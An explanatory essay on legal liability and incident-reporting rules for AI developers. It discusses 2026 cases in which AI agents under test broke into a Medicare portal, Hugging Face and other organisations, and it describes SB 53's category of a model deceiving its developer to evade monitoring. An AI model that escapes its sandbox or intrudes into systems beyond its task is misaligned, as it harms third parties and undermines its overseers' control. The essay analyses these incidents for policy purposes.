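For risks too large to insure, Weil proposed punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. A court would impose them after a smaller accident that showed the company had also been running the larger risk. A simple version of the calculation is:

D = (p_c × L_c) / p_a

- D is the punitive damages.
- p_c is the probability of the uninsurable catastrophe.
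- L_c is the loss it would have caused.
- p_a is the probability of the smaller accident that did happen.

Suppose a project had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the break-in at the software firm. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million. D, the amount the company would pay for the break-in, is therefore $10 billion, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that much is also an expected loss of $10 million. This gives the company a reason, before it starts the project, to spend money on preventing the catastrophe, even though no court could make it pay for one.

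The weakness of Weil's proposal is that nobody knows p_c. If the court's expert puts it at one in 100 million, the award falls to $100 million. Current law is also an obstacle, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something close to them, a requirement Weil would drop. In 2003 the Supreme Court also held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the software firm's damage was $20 million, Weil's award would be 500 times that. Still, few other liability proposals would make a company take a near miss as seriously as the disaster it avoided.

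### What the EU did

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier to prove. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the company's fault caused the AI system's output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

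The EU replaced its 1985 product liability rules with a directive, adopted in 2024, that counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026.

This will help someone whose AI assistant deletes their family photographs. It would not help the software firm, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes property used solely for work. A developer also has a defence if it had neither placed its agent on the market nor put it into service. That defence would probably cover an agent in testing, though it might not cover one that the company's European staff used in their daily work.

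### Three cases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents under test broke into real computer systems, and for once outsiders learned roughly when.

| | Medicare portal, Australia | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11–13 July | During evaluations going back to April |
| Was the model released? | No | One was, and a more capable one was not | At least one was not |
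| Who brought it to light | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When the developer knew | By 12 August | 20 July | By 30 July |
| Whom the developer told | An Australian agency, on 10 September | The public, on 21 July | The public, on 30 July |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, discovered and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. In a statement the next day, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI said that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. It had been testing both internally for hacking ability, with their refusals reduced. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and understood that an AI agent was behind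 it, but still depended on OpenAI to confirm whose agent it was.

The Medicare breach was much quieter. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
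- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

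OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian government agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

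On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally.

### What SB 53 required

California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026. It gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, recognises four kinds of incident:

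1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

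None of the three cases plainly fits. Nobody is known to have been injured, which rules out the first and third. The second requires a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a danger nobody expected.

The fourth kind of incident offers the best argument that the Hugging Face attack was reportable. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not trying to make them deceive it. But breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deception, and somebody would have to judge whether the escape showed a higher risk of catastrophe. California said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener,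 who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill's definition would have fitted the attack better, because it counted a serious failure of controls even if no one was hurt.

Outsiders cannot be sure that the law covered the models OpenAI named. By May 2026, Epoch AI had placed only one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, above the law's compute threshold, and it was not one of those models.

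The deadlines would have made a difference in only one of the cases. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. For Anthropic, the deadline would have run from the day it discovered each breach, which could have been much later than the breach itself. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in any of the cases because none involved imminent danger to life.

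Even a timely report about Medicare would have gone to an office in California. That office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not require anyone to tell the victim. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's yearly summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated. The Carnegie report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) predicts that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but SB 53 was not written to provide them.

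Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that doesn't check its old logs never has to report what is in them. Checking is expensive. Information Age reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that companies would have to look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, a description that fits the Medicare breach well.

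New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its definitions closely follow California's. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This provision most closely matches what happened in 2026, but the code is voluntary, and the EU AI Act may not cover a model that the company never releases.

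### California's lawsuit

In August 2026, a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, without waiting for a better reporting law (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania statement's claim that OpenAI "released" an experimental model is misleading, because the stronger of the two models was still in internal testing.

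On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, an activity that harms a community or a large number of people. Both laws are far older than SB 53, so the state could have brought much the same case in mid-2023 if it had known of such an attack.

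Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also pointed out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A developer that publishes its worries gives its opponents evidence that it could foresee the harm. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This defence suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but also that the whole industry knew of the danger.

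In a nuisance claim, the state does not have to show that a particular victim lost money. It can also ask a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, which a negligence claim by Hugging Face might not achieve. But courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. A California appeals court upheld such a claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

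The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each time as one violation, the total would be a little over $200,000, less than OpenAI spends on searching its logs in half a day. The state may count violations differently, and it is also asking the court to take any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

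Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so Hugging Face itself could not sue under it. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

### The FTC and the Australian parliament

The FTC had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack. In mid-October it formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It had announced no findings by early December.

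Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products cause. He compares AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. That comparison works when a person orders an agent to hack a bank, but it is less helpful for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and nobody had told it to break in.

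At a hearing of the Australian inquiry on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged it was up to them whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a legal duty. Kwon wanted society's representatives to decide more, "so we are not making all these decisions".

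On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory standards that would require frontier companies to report incidents promptly to a new regulator. The parliamentary committee's final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises, recommends clear deadlines for incident reports and evaluators with "employee-like access" to the labs. These proposals have not yet changed Australian law, and the government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken any existing law.

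To address companies' main reason for keeping quiet, the committee also wants to stop regulators from imposing penalties based on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish the company for what they found. California offers no comparable protection. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but not from the attorney general, and in his lawsuit Bonta is already using the 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to his office.
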